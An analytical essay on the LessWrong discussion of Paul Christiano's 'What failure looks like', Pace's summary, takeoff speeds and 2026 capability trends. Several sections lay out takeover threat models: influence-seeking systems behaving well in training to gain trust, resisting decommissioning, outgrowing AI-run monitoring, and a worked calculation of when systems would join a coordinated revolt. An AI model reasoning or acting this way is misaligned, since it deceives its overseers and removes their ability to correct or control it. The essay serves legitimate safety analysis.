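# Ben Pace's summary of the debate over Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like"

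## Christiano's essay, the comments on it and Pace's summary

*What failure looks like* is an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on how the development of artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. He published it on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members write a great deal about the dangers of AI, and readers responded with a long thread of comments. On 29 July 2020 Ben Pace, who works on the site, published *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*. The post is a distillation, meaning a shorter restatement of the essay and comments written so that others can read and cite it.

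### The two stories

In "What failure looks like", Christiano asks what happens if nobody solves the problem of *intent alignment*, which is the problem of building AI that is trying to do what its creators want. He assumes fairly gradual progress, with companies, police forces and governments handing more and more of their work to AI. He thinks failure will probably not look like the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious machine surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

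Under Christiano's definition, an AI that is "trying" to help is aligned, even if it misjudges its user's wishes or the state of the world and does harm as a result. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, explained the definition this way, and argued against it, in a review that LessWrong's organisers later excerpted in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020). Both of Christiano's stories therefore concern systems with the wrong aims, rather than systems that make mistakes while sincerely trying to help.

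Part I, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, but helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants takes understanding as well as trial and error. Machine learning widens this difference because it can search an enormous number of strategies for those that raise a measured score. People will try to direct this search with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for actual crime. For a while they will notice and fix proxies that go wrong. Then the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, and automated trial and error will take over that job too, again in pursuit of something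 measurable. States that try to slow this process will fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, but human intentions will have less and less influence until they no longer set society's course.

Part II, "going out with a bang", concerns influence-seeking systems, which are AI systems that act to gain or keep power over events, including control of money, institutions or armed force. Christiano fears that developers will produce some of these by accident, because performing well in training helps a system gain influence. At first such systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated corporation disappears with its money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being decommissioned. If people handle these small incidents well, they may never get a larger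 warning shot, a harmful but recoverable incident that alerts them to the danger. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail or defect at about the same time, each failure making the others worse. Influence-seeking systems then have less to gain from behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off such a failure, which leaves people with powerful systems that they probably cannot remove. Christiano also allows for a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders one day issue an order and it is not carried out.

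### What Pace did with the thread

The thread under the essay now has 55 comments, some of them written after Pace's post. Several are short essays, and Christiano answers critics at length, sometimes conceding that his original wording had misled people. The LessWrong moderator habryka promoted the essay on the site, expecting it and the discussion to serve as a reference work for quite a while. Pace observed that comments often hold valuable additions but are long, involved and harder to cite than posts. He wanted to find out whether LessWrong could develop norms and software features that would make summaries of them routine, and he summarized this thread as a first trial.

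In a comment under the essay, Pace said he had cut the essay to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs, and asked Christiano and the commenters to check the result. In the post itself, he offered to add other people's summaries if they seemed good and to accept edits, though he didn't promise to spend much time negotiating over them. Ideally, the post would become something like a publicly editable wiki. One early reader preferred an eleven-paragraph summary of the essay to a three-paragraph one, which the reader thought lost too many important details. Pace's post now has only one version. The same reader wondered where to reply to a point from the old thread, since a reply under the summary would be easier to find but would split the discussion, and someone might then have to summarize the new comments too.

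After the retelling of the two stories come six short entries on the discussion, each with a line of credit.

| Pace's entry | Credited to |
|---|---|
| This is not a comprehensive list of AI risks | Wei Dai, Paul Christiano |
| Parts of the stereotypical AI movie story may still apply | Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano |
| Multipolar outcomes are possible | Richard Ngo, Wei Dai |
| These failure modes are very general and may already be occurring | Zvi Mowshowitz |
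| A faster takeoff may emphasise different failures | Buck Shlegeris, Ben Pace |
| We can get more evidence and data from history | Grue_Slinky, in a separate post |

The table does not match the comment thread exactly. Grue_Slinky's contribution was a separate post, and Shlegeris has no comment under the essay, so Pace must have drawn the entry on takeoff from a conversation elsewhere. Pace also credits none of the six entries to Tobias Baumann, who doubted that AI would make these old institutional failings any worse, or to Jan Kulveit, who gave reasons for cautious optimism about both stories. Pace's summary ends with a heading for discussion "not yet summarised".

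At least one reader took up the offer to contribute, in a comment under Pace's post headed with the claim that the systems in Part I are neither "narrow" nor "non-agentic". The comment follows the form of Pace's entries, including a closing line that credits Ngo and Christiano for an exchange under another post. That post is probably Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, which links to *What failure looks like* and dates from 19 January 2021. If so, the comment is at least five months newer than the summary. Pace never moved it into the body of his post.

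The entry's writer admits to having misread Part I, as Ngo did, as a story about a takeover by AI systems too limited to count as agents. The entry corrects this reading. Christiano meant the systems to be equally capable and equally goal-directed in both stories, but to learn different goals in training. In Part II they learn to seek influence, and behave well only while that helps them gain it. In Part I they learn to produce high scores, or to do things that look good to the people giving feedback, rather than to give people what they actually want, as their designers intended. Christiano has since gone further. A later comment under the essay quotes him as treating the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or a framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he regards as the main way the problem becomes permanent.

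### How Pace retells the stories

Pace renamed the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". Several readers objected to the second name because it suggested to them misuse by malicious people. The first name also has a drawback, since people lose control in both stories and Christiano reserves the phrase "totally lose control" for the outcome of Part II. The new names also make the stories seem more distinct than they are in Christiano's essay. According to Pace, the key distinction is that the systems in the second story take clear adversarial action, while those in the first are just trying to do their jobs very well. Christiano, however, writes that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Someone who read only Pace's version could easily form the misunderstanding that the later entry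 is meant to correct.

Pace's summary also drops some of Christiano's uncertainty. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and calls it very plausible that they would appear by default. Pace says they *will* eventually appear by default unless people learn how to prevent it. Christiano says that *if* people handle small failures well, they may get no medium-sized ones; Pace says that people will likely do so. Small changes like these are common when a text is cut to half its length, but these all make the prediction firmer. Two other cuts matter more. Pace leaves out the quiet version of Part II, including its example of an ignored military order. He also replaces Christiano's explanation that countries cannot simply stop because they would fall behind their rivals. Pace instead compares giving up AI to living like the Amish, which most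 people would never consider, and so presents a problem of competition between states as a matter of taste.

Pace called the summary "an okay job" and warned that most of its errors were probably in the places where it stressed concrete details more than the original did. The description of daily life in Part I shows that the warning was accurate. Pace describes a world in which GDP is rising fast, crime is down and life-satisfaction ratings are up, but says that behind these figures nobody is building new things, crime continues and "people's lives will be miserable". Christiano's essay does contrast reported life satisfaction with a good life, and reported crime with actual crime. But Christiano also writes of the same period, "People really will be getting richer for a while."

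Pace runs together the stages of Christiano's story, and their order is part of the argument. The miserable world Pace describes could be a later stage, since Christiano does expect the proxies to diverge badly from what people want in the end, with companies resorting to extortion and police forces coercing citizens. But before that, educated people are unsure whether the state of affairs is good or bad, because much of what they see is good. Their wealth is real, and the forces taking control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. This helps to explain why reform movements are badly aimed and why no consensus forms. If everyone were already miserable, they would know it without statistics, and it would be harder to explain why they kept trusting the figures. Sam Clarke, who could not find a very short summary to point people to, wrote one that keeps the sequence. In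 *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, the world at first "looks great from a human perspective" and most people are much richer than today, and only then do things go badly.

### The 2019 Review

Four months after Pace's post, on 1 December 2020, LessWrong opened its review of posts published there in 2019. The site reviews each year's posts about a year later, so that the excitement over them has time to fade. The organisers wanted to reward good writing, choose essays for a book, and find out what the community thought of its most important posts. According to *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, members spent two weeks nominating posts and four weeks reviewing them, then voted for two weeks in January. Each voter had 500 points to distribute under quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post uses more points than the last. The organisers also hoped to reduce what they called research debt,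 meaning good ideas that nobody has yet explained well. Discussing that aim, one participant argued that writing a new post, as Pace had done, distils ideas better than revising an old one.

The organisers announced in *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (1 February 2021) that 88 people had voted on 116 posts. Christiano's essay ranked first among the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the points that users earn when others vote for their contributions. The introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a series on how training can produce systems with goals of their own, ranked second. This is good evidence that the forum's established members valued Christiano's essay, but weaker evidence that they believed it, since one participant complained that nobody had settled whether a vote was supposed to express agreement.

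Commenters explained why they valued the essay. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that it had few concrete details but found even its abstract stories more compelling than the usual ones, which tend to describe a world that ignores the danger. He thought Part II in particular was still a good description of what he was working to prevent. Zack Davis compared the essay with earlier thinking about AI risk. Followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had long thought about a single AI that improves itself to superintelligence in a world much like the present one. Davis said Christiano had shown how the same dangers might play out after AI had already changed society. In that scenario, the treacherous turn, the point at which an AI that behaved well while weak begins to act against people because it can now succeed, would happen piecemeal in many systems.

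The user orthonormal valued the essay as a counterweight to the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The two camps shared many concepts, and orthonormal thought they disagreed mainly about the chance of making AI safe by adapting current methods. The most critical of the four, niplav, had first read the essay only half a year earlier, after seeing people recommend it as a better alternative to stories of explosive self-improvement, and had not followed the comments when they appeared. Pace had such readers in mind, though niplav's review does not mention his summary. Part I seemed to niplav to fit things that were already happening, such as the internet capturing people's attention. Niplav thought Part II held up "pretty well" but needed a lot of coordination among systems of differing intelligence, each with a reason to move before the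 others. Niplav also wished that Christiano had linked to some of the earlier work, since he had said that none of these concerns was new.

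## Which catastrophes the essay covers: other risks and faster takeoff

In the most upvoted comment under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected to its scope. Wei Dai called AI risk "disjunctive", meaning that catastrophe could arrive by any of several separate routes, and was therefore unsure that any single story, even one as broad as Christiano's, could cover most of the probability. The comment lists five scenarios that don't fit the essay or that its readers might overlook.

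1. Memetic warfare, a struggle to spread ideas in which AI supplies the weapons, leaves all humans effectively insane.
2. Groups of people set off to colonise the universe with their AI systems, and each builds its own utopia. Nothing protects them from their own philosophical mistakes, so some of the utopias are terrible and others waste the chance of something much better.
3. Companies run by AI merge far more easily than human ones, because AI systems can combine their goals or become copies of each other. Some countries forbid such mergers, but others allow them in order to compete, until one AI controls a whole economy, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and makes a treacherous turn.
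4. AI systems fix their values too early, either to make merging easier or to protect those values from manipulation and drift. What they fix is a version of human values that people would reject if they understood their own values better.
5. The classic sudden takeover happens after all, for example because of a hardware overhang. This is a large stock of computing power that already exists when somebody finds the last missing idea for human-level AI.

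### The dispute over sorting

Christiano replied that the merging economies and the sudden takeover were risk factors that compound the danger he had described and change its details but not its broad outline. He called memetic warfare, bad utopias and premature lock-in different problems from intent alignment, though AI that tries to do what people want might help with them. He had deliberately described failure under something close to business as usual because he thought people would otherwise confuse doubts about an aggravating factor, such as war or a fast takeoff, with doubts about whether there was any risk.

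Wei Dai would have sorted two of the scenarios the opposite way. The ease with which AI systems merge seemed to Wei Dai a separate problem from intent alignment, while memetic warfare seemed an extreme case of Part I, in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. Christiano's essay gives some support to the view on memetic warfare. Its first example contrasts the easy goal of persuading someone with the hard goal of helping them figure out what is true, and Christiano thanks Wei Dai there for making the example crisp.

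Christiano has the better case on mergers. The merger scenario ends in a treacherous turn, which an AI would have no reason to make if it were trying to do what its creators wanted. Wei Dai's longer list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, comes close to Christiano's view on this point. It describes both AI systems that cooperate unusually well and computing power that is too cheap as "leading to one or more of the above". Wei Dai concedes there that the list isn't fully disjunctive.

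Wei Dai asked whether anyone should act differently depending on the category, and Christiano did not answer in the thread. The category matters at least for memetic warfare. If memetic warfare is a separate problem, a company could solve intent alignment completely and still make things worse, because its obedient systems would write effective propaganda for whoever asked. If it belongs to Part I, research on getting AI to pursue things that are hard to measure, such as a reader's understanding, should also help against propaganda.

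Part of the disagreement came from a misreading. Wei Dai took Christiano's remark about what failure will probably not look like to cover AI risk in general. Christiano limits the claim to intent alignment a little later, but Wei Dai missed that sentence, partly because of a formatting bug on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Even after the correction, Wei Dai had a broader worry that a vivid story about one risk easily sticks in a reader's mind, and that the reader may come to see it as the main or only risk unless the writer strongly emphasizes that there are many others.

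Pace partly followed this advice. He warns in the heading of the first of his six entries on the discussion that the list of risks is not comprehensive. But the warning comes after two stories that he had made more concrete than the originals, and it mentions "two other key problems" instead of Wei Dai's five scenarios. Pace also adopts Christiano's boundary around intent alignment without mentioning that Wei Dai had disputed where it lay, so someone who read only the summary would think that Christiano and Wei Dai had agreed.

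### What researchers thought in 2020

A survey conducted in August 2020, the month after Pace's post, offers a rough test of Wei Dai's claim, though only as a record of opinion at the time. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (June 2021) reports the results. The survey team wrote to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that it had happened through each of the following: a sudden takeover by a single AI, Part I, Part II, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

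The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, although most of the ones respondents described had never appeared in a public write-up. So the typical respondent agreed with Wei Dai that no single story was likely to cover most cases. But respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less.

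Christiano, however, regards the sudden takeover as a variant of the failure he describes, and the median respondent gave a total of 50% to the takeover, Part I and Part II. (The three separate medians add up to less than 40%, but they need not add up to the median total.) Under his sorting, one broad account of misaligned AI would cover about half of the probability, so whether the survey supports Wei Dai depends largely on which sorting one accepts.

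The respondents were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). The categories also overlap more than the percentages suggest. The team counted Part I only where neither Part II nor the sudden takeover also occurred, although Christiano expects Part I to lead into Part II. In comments on the survey's LessWrong copy, the team acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

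### Slow and fast takeoff

In the same survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since their first year in the field. They may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, but views on the speed of AI progress were also changing, and "slow" had acquired an unusual meaning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries and "fast takeoff" for one lasting minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists these definitions alongside Christiano's, which are based on economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

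Output must grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Even Christiano's *slow* takeoff involves faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

A slow takeoff could also feel very abrupt to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the figures are as follows:

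| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, even though growth goes from 2% to 100% in four years. Christiano accepted a similar point in a reply to Carl Shulman, during a dispute about whether his stories involve robot armies. He wrote that the period Part I describes "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. He had focused on it because he thought it was the last time people could still change the outcome.

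The confusion over speed also explains Pace's entry on takeoff, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris and himself. Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019 under the title *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He called Christiano's two stories a pretty reasonable description of what would go wrong if takeoff were slow, but added that his view wasn't much independent evidence, since most of his picture of slow takeoff came from talking to Christiano. Another participant was surprised, because a story that ends "with a bang" sounded like a fast takeoff. That participant was almost certainly Pace, because his entry repeats the definition given in the reply nearly word for word.

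The thread resolved the puzzle by separating the growth of power from the loss of control. An army planning a coup may gain strength gradually, but the president loses control all at once, when the officers decide the army is strong enough. Pace left this analogy out of his entry but kept the idea in his retelling of Part II, where capabilities increase gradually and the turn is "fairly sudden and binary".

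Shlegeris was undecided about how fast takeoff would be. Simple mathematical models mostly showed AI progress as continuous, and AI Impacts had catalogued many technologies that improved without sudden jumps, but he sometimes felt that something had to "click" before a system could be smart in an important way. He found Christiano's arguments for a slow takeoff persuasive when talking to Christiano, and the arguments for a fast one somewhat persuasive when talking to colleagues.

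Pace's entry says that the essay is specifically about a slow takeoff and that a faster one "may see other failures". Shlegeris's answer supports the first claim, but Christiano had already addressed the second in the essay. He wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the caricature of a sudden takeover, because AI would have less time to spread through society. But he thought the basic problems would be "essentially the same", only inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

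Someone who expects a fast takeoff could reasonably set the essay aside based on Pace's wording, but Christiano's version implies that they should look for the same faults inside a company. For example, its researchers might trust test scores for work they can no longer check, or a model might behave well in testing because that is how it gets more responsibility. Some of Part II would be harder to apply, since a cascade of failures across armies, companies and police forces can only happen once they all depend on AI.

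### Growth and capability in late 2026

So far the economy shows no takeoff of either sort. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year over recent decades, which adds up to less than 13% over four years. Even a slow takeoff requires output to double in that time.

Measures of capability have moved much faster. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

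The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation for this in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, this would be a small case of the overhang in Wei Dai's fifth scenario, and the rapid improvement should end once OpenAI has caught up. gw proposes this as the default explanation. The graph has less than a year of data since the change, which is too little to distinguish a temporary catch-up from a lasting acceleration.

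Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's falling loss curve but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An index of general capability gives a less dramatic picture. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist observed on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, that each company's rate of improvement on the index had roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump was a delayed version of OpenAI's, caused by the same training methods, and doubts the popular explanation that AI agents had begun to speed up AI research.

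That explanation matters because such a feedback loop is the main route to a fast takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers a separate METR assessment of how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic. He takes it as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. He thinks the key question is whether the loop could keep accelerating without more computing power. If it could, and if AI then began to double world output within a year, there might not be time for output to double over four years first. In that case, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, after years of normal-looking economic statistics.

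The possibility that the basic problems would occur inside a lab is also less hypothetical than in 2019. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight because alignment remains so uncertain. A limit on loss applies while a company is still developing a model, so it addresses the setting Christiano had in mind for a fast takeoff.

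In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI, and argue that AI will affect the economy only as fast as people and organisations change. Modest economic growth fits this view, and if it is right, the gradual spread of AI that Christiano described remains the case to prepare for. Their argument is less reassuring about AI labs, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or armies to adapt.

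## Whether AI systems would seek power and act together

Part II depends on the claims that training will produce some AI systems that seek influence and that many of these systems will turn against people at about the same time. It depends on them whether the systems are spread through society or still inside a lab. Readers of the essay disputed both claims.

### How training could favour influence-seekers

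Christiano describes machine learning as a search through an enormous number of policies, which are rules for turning what a system observes into what it does. Training keeps and refines the policies that score well. Eventually some of them will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach particular goals. If one of these policies has influence as its goal, it can work out that developers deploy and trust systems that score well, so it will try to score well. A policy that shares the developers' goals will score well too, and the developers cannot tell the two apart by their scores.

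Four years after the essay appeared, Erich Grunewald asked whether this argument was circular, since training responds only to the score and it was unclear why it would matter that a high score also brings influence. Christiano gave the example of a policy whose goal is to have more paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that a good score now will lead to more paperclips later, and training could then select it for that score. Training can therefore favor an influence-seeking system by rewarding only good performance, because the system has its own reason to perform well.

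Christiano worries that influence-seeking policies could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. He finds some reassurance in the fact that training makes small changes to policies that already work, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he doubts that this protection would last. If a system became sophisticated while it still understood the intended goal imperfectly, making it slightly more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as making it understand the goal better. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that training would produce influence-seekers almost every time, even if developers tried hard to avoid them.

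Testing could make this worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while whoever runs them understands more than the influence-seeker does. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system, and the AI inside it will face the same pressure to seek influence.

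John Maxwell tested the argument on a real system, an AI that played a boat-racing game. It was rewarded for collecting power-ups, so it did that instead of completing the race as its developers intended. Maxwell argued that if doing what developers want is the best way to gain influence, the AI should have raced properly. Its developers would then have trusted it and left the simulation running, and it could have collected power-ups forever. Maxwell expected the reply that the AI knew nothing about its developers, but thought that such knowledge would make no difference. Manipulating a simulated operator would not produce power-ups in the game, and if it somehow did, the developers would see this in the recording.

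Maxwell had described a system that seeks influence as a means to a given goal. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, from variation that is random at the lowest level, whatever goal the developers had specified. Maxwell recognised this as a new framing of "daemons", an older term for goal-directed processes that appear inside a search and pursue their own ends. Wei Dai thought the essay should make the connection explicit, and its introduction now calls Part II an instance of optimization daemons. The user TurnTrout asked whether the danger would remain if the training goal penalised gaining influence. Vlad Mikulik answered that it could, because an agent need not pursue the goal that training used to select it.

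The boat is weak evidence against Christiano because it was far too simple to reason about its own training, and his argument applies only to systems that can. But his reply also means that dangerous and harmless systems may behave identically in training, so good behaviour there can't do much to confirm or refute the theory.

Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking policies may need more computation than straightforward ones, presumably because they have to work out both what the developers want and how to use it for their own ends. Training that penalises computation could then suppress some of them. Kulveit guessed that similar limits help keep human minds stable, but did not know whether they would work at every scale. The difference in computation could be small in a large model, which needs to understand its users well anyway.

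### Robot armies

Carl Shulman thought the essay's wording systematically misled many readers into thinking that Christiano's stories did not involve robot armies seizing control of the world. He argued that by the time of the catastrophe any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would control military force that people could not overcome. As an example, he pointed to a *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews, who wrote that the first scenario did not precisely envision extinction. Matthews also took "influence" to mean influence over other people, like the kind a start-up founder needs with investors.

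Christiano agreed that *Vox* had misunderstood him. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military as a central example, and he said he should change the word, though it is still in the essay. At first he resisted giving armies more emphasis. He expected failure to come soon after it became possible, before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, and he feared that talk of armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman answered that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that knowing this helps people understand the end state. Christiano then conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by his example of the ignored military order.

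Christiano and Shulman disagreed for longer about Part I. Christiano thought that if the only problem were specifying goals, developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by having them take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Shulman reminded him of his earlier warning that an AI judged by what its sensors show may find it easier to tamper with the sensors than to improve the world. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering pass through intermediate stages, at which a weaker AI could notice hints of corruption and give a low reward. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

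Some of the disagreement came from different expectations about how badly things would go. Christiano's median forecast was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures he found most realistic were close calls, in which people had already dealt with the most obvious dangers. But he accepted that a robot takeover would follow Part I, perhaps on the order of a year later. He called Part I misleading on this point, especially its last sentence, in which people spread through the stars while their values slowly lose ground.

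Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether armies mattered that much even in Part II. She could easily imagine AI taking over mostly through persuasion and manipulation, and eliminating people only as an "afterthought", once it was in control and had machines to replace them. Everyone might agree to a "voluntary" euthanasia without understanding what it was, and any fighting might be mostly between humans. Her account of how AI might gain control is compatible with Shulman's main point, which was that this control would include force.

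In his entry, Pace calls it an open question whether either story is likely to end with robot armies committing genocide. He includes the dispute about whether a camera feed showing no murders could be accurate or fabricated, and he rightly says that the initial takeover doesn't require mass killing. He also expects humanity to end soon after a treacherous turn. But because he asks only about genocide, he leaves out Christiano and Shulman's agreement that AI ends up controlling armed force in both stories. He also omits the estimate of about a year. Nothing in the entry would correct readers who, like Matthews, took Part I to be the peaceful story.

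Pace also writes there of "an adversarial actor" who might use military AI to commit genocide, which sounds like a human criminal. His title for Part II, "failure by enemy action", had the same drawback. The main objector under his post saw the danger as an accident. This was very probably Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since the comment uses that series' term "mesa-optimizers" for learned systems with goals of their own. Pace replied that accident and adversarial action were "sort of the same thing" here, because the accident consists of building agents that later act against their makers. The objector answered that even "enemy AIs" gave the wrong picture, since such systems need not hate anyone, and recommended Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking". Pace first defended his title as helpfully concrete, then wrote that he had changed his mind and found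 it "very confusing". He said he would edit it, perhaps that day, but never did.

### Why the systems might turn together

Richard Ngo doubted that influence-seeking systems would want a catastrophe. The most influential systems would have the most to lose, so he expected them to police each other and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to the world's political leaders. Humanity might not recover if all of them launched coups at once, but that doesn't make such coups likely unless the leaders have some strong way of coordinating and of holding each other to a deal through the chaos that followed.

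Wei Dai suggested several reasons why AI systems might benefit from a catastrophe. They might expect people to unite eventually and take back the systems' influence. They might be able to seize human property in the confusion, or people might give them more power, hoping they would deal with the emergency. Wei Dai also thought that a joint defection could happen without strong coordination, and gave the example of China's Warlord Era, in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders became warlords at about the same time. In this view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because most of them couldn't do anything better after a coup than they can with the power they already have.

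The Chinese example is a good answer to Ngo's claim about binding agreements. The warlords fought each other for years afterward, so they clearly had no such agreement, yet the old order still fell. The example is a weaker answer to the claim about incentives, because the central government was already falling apart, which left commanders with less and less to be loyal to.

Ngo then narrowed the issue to whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would gain from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether AI wouldn't reach that level sooner or later if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said it probably would, but that he was very uncertain, because the outcome depended on a number of messy details:

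- how the balance between attack and defence changes as systems grow more powerful;
- what share of the powerful systems are mostly aligned;
- whether influence-seeking systems are willing to gamble (Ngo's term is "risk-neutral");
- how they govern themselves;
- how compatible their preferences are with human ones;
- how well people can understand the most important scientific advances to come.

He mostly questioned whether things would go badly in this particular way. Wei Dai pointed out that the main alternative was hardly better, since systems that expected to gain most of the universe anyway might have no reason to rush.

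Pace reduces this exchange to the claim that the outcome could be multipolar, with several powerful parties remaining and none dominating. He writes that the systems may cooperate or fight, and that this can change how they grab power. He omits all of Ngo's conditions. He also weakens Ngo's objection. Ngo was asking whether the systems' own interests might prevent the catastrophe, but Pace treats their relations as a detail of how it would unfold. The thread's clearest picture of a multipolar outcome came from Shulman, who imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remained under human control.

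Christiano gave Ngo a fuller answer in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He described a world in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and a single misbehaving system is generally not a problem because others will oppose or report it. Trying to take over then makes sense for a system only if the others are going to try too. As in a revolt or a coup, this produces two stable situations. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it doesn't, or no system fears the others because each expects them to join in. A war could move the world from the first to the second by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. A few defections could also do it, since each makes the loss of human control look more likely and so encourages more.

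Ngo's objection applies much more strongly to powerful systems than to weak ones. Suppose a successful revolt would leave a system with 20% of the world's influence, and a failed one would leave it with none. If the system holds 10% now and cares only about its average result, it should join when it thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If it holds 1%, it should join at anything above 5%. Weak systems could therefore start a cascade that improves the odds for the rest.

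### Whether the story is too vague

Ngo later quoted the essay's examples of influence-seeking systems and called them "all very vague". Christiano describes a few automated systems going "off the rails" after a local shock and setting off others. Ngo complained that this didn't specify what the systems would be doing or which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether AI would have to control armies or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He lowered his confidence in the scenario as a result. Pace's summary doesn't include this complaint, which may have come later.

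Christiano partly anticipated this objection in the essay, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe will necessarily be very unlikely. This is a fair reason for leaving out the plot, since every added detail makes a story less probable. It is a weaker defence against Ngo, who wanted to know the conditions under which a failure becomes irreversible, because those conditions can be described in general terms. Soon after the essay appeared, the user Shmi asked whether anyone was simulating Christiano's ideas numerically. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* now offers a quantitative model of the race between AI and human oversight. The model explicitly includes the dynamics of both Part I and Part II, and because it is quantitative, it has to specify what the essay leaves open.

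Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and does not discuss Christiano. Ngo objected that a story included too little about its final events, whereas Barnett and his co-authors object that a theory makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that come before such events. They compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should think so without specific evidence. They also expect a long intermediate period in which AI is powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, and in which developers can find and fix faults.

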